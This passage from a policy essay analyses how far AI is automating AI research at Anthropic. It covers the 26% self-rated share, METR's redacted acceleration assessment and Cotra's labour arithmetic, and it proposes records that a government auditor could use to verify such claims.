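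Along with the warning, the Prime Minister proposed that the G20 countries agree on four guardrails, called the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the wrong hands. He set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but did not say he would require them to accept it.

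Two details bear on his independence from developers. On 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, he spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis and asked what they were seeing in their own research, so information from the companies reached him both directly and through AISI's figures. His office also said that models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", although several developers had expected roughly this pace or a quicker one.

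Unlike Sunak in 2023, however, Burnham had a state body with its own test results that had sorted through the companies' evidence and written down how unsure it was. The public could read the letter the next day.

### What "26%" means

Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on Claude models to rate the work. It is the closest thing to a public measure of AI's share in AI research, but it is hard to interpret.

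A Claude model used as the rater may credit Claude too generously. Suppose it recognises 90% of the projects that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with 10% of those that people led. If the true share of projects led by Claude is $s$, the measured share is $0.9s + 0.1(1-s)$, so a measured share of 26% would mean a true share of 20%.

But the February figure limits how large this error could be. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work, the February figure would also have been at least 10%, but it was under 1%. So unless Anthropic changed the rater or the kind of work it rated, this error cannot explain much of the rise. A tendency to mistake mixed projects for AI-led ones might explain much of it, because people and models worked together more closely by August and the rater would have had many more mixed projects to misclassify.

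The denominator also matters. Agents' shares of tasks, hours and valuable results could be very different, because agents can do many small tasks. A company that let Claude run a thousand small experiments could raise the share of tasks done by agents without changing their share of valuable results.

Extrapolating from the two figures is also hazardous, because the choice of curve can shift the forecast by a year or so. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches half of the research in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, the usual pattern when a new method replaces an old one, reaches half before the end of October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with perhaps near-full automation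 by the end of that year.

### METR inside Anthropic

Before the autumn, outsiders could only argue from public models. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have produced it with a one-off increase in computing power.

Anthropic later let METR look at its records, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. METR says Anthropic provided metrics on each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.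 Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI itself probably caused most of the speedup, though with considerable uncertainty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help rival developers. METR could still report its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, and it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on tests of public models, that abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

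METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February account of the risks from automated research and found that the account did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the company's survey of its own staff weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and it is known to be difficult to get accurate answers about how much AI helps. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later edition, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

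Anthropic said only, in its securities filing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted parts. The public evidence gives a range of 1.3 to 3, which includes the threshold of 2, so it cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

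Cotra also works out what a doubling implies about researchers. Let progress come from more computing power, growing at a rate $c$, and from better methods, growing at a rate $m$. If computing power keeps growing as before, then doubling the total requires a new rate $m'$ with

$$c + m' = 2(c + m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{m'}{m} = 2 + \frac{c}{m}$$

If methods and computing power contribute equally at the start, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods contributed twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

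Better methods require researchers' labour, but also experiments, which need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed grows with the square of the gain, so a threefold gain takes nine times as much labour and a twofold gain takes four times as much. Cotra also allows for the easiest ideas running out faster and arrives at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve.

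The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems. If labour accounted for 30% of the process instead of half, a 2.5-fold gain in methods would need about 21 times the labour. METR's trial of programmers also showed that technical staff can badly misjudge their own productivity gains.

Outsiders again underestimated this speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows AI progress closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. The company's estimate was closer, but it had records that the outsiders lacked.

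### Records that would let a state check

The British Parliament has already tried to see the redacted material. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full report (White, 2026). She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Commons committees can formally order a company to produce papers, but they have little means of enforcing an order against one based in California.

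Anthropic says it objects to competitors learning its methods. A government auditor bound by secrecy would not publish them, and AISI already keeps many of its test results private for commercial reasons. The objection is stronger against a committee of MPs, whose work is mostly public, than against a few officials in a secure room. The OTA studied missile defence under much the same conditions.

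An auditor could check the 26% figure with only a random sample of the rated projects and the instructions given to the rating model. Human experts would classify each sampled project without seeing how Claude rated it. A sample of about 300 projects would estimate a share near 26% to within five percentage points. The auditor should also take a sample from February, since the rise in the share matters more than its level.

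The claim about speed needs other records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of what Anthropic has shown it before, including the results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the questions in its staff survey. Three further kinds would be more useful:

- dated benchmark scores for every internal model, released or not, which would remove the distortion caused by companies holding models back
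- a ledger of computing power by purpose, which would show whether a jump came from better methods or simply from a larger training run
- the company's own forecasts for its next model, sealed before training and opened afterwards

The last of these would also give officials a series of forecasts that a developer made for its own use and had no reason to slant, which the public record lacks. METR saw such forecasts at Anthropic. A government that kept copies could start scoring them for accuracy when the next model was finished.

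Some uncertainty would remain even with access to every company record, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. A company could estimate this by doing some randomly chosen research projects with older models, as METR did on a small scale with programmers. The experiment would slow the company down in a race with competitors, and no law in Europe, California or Washington currently requires it.
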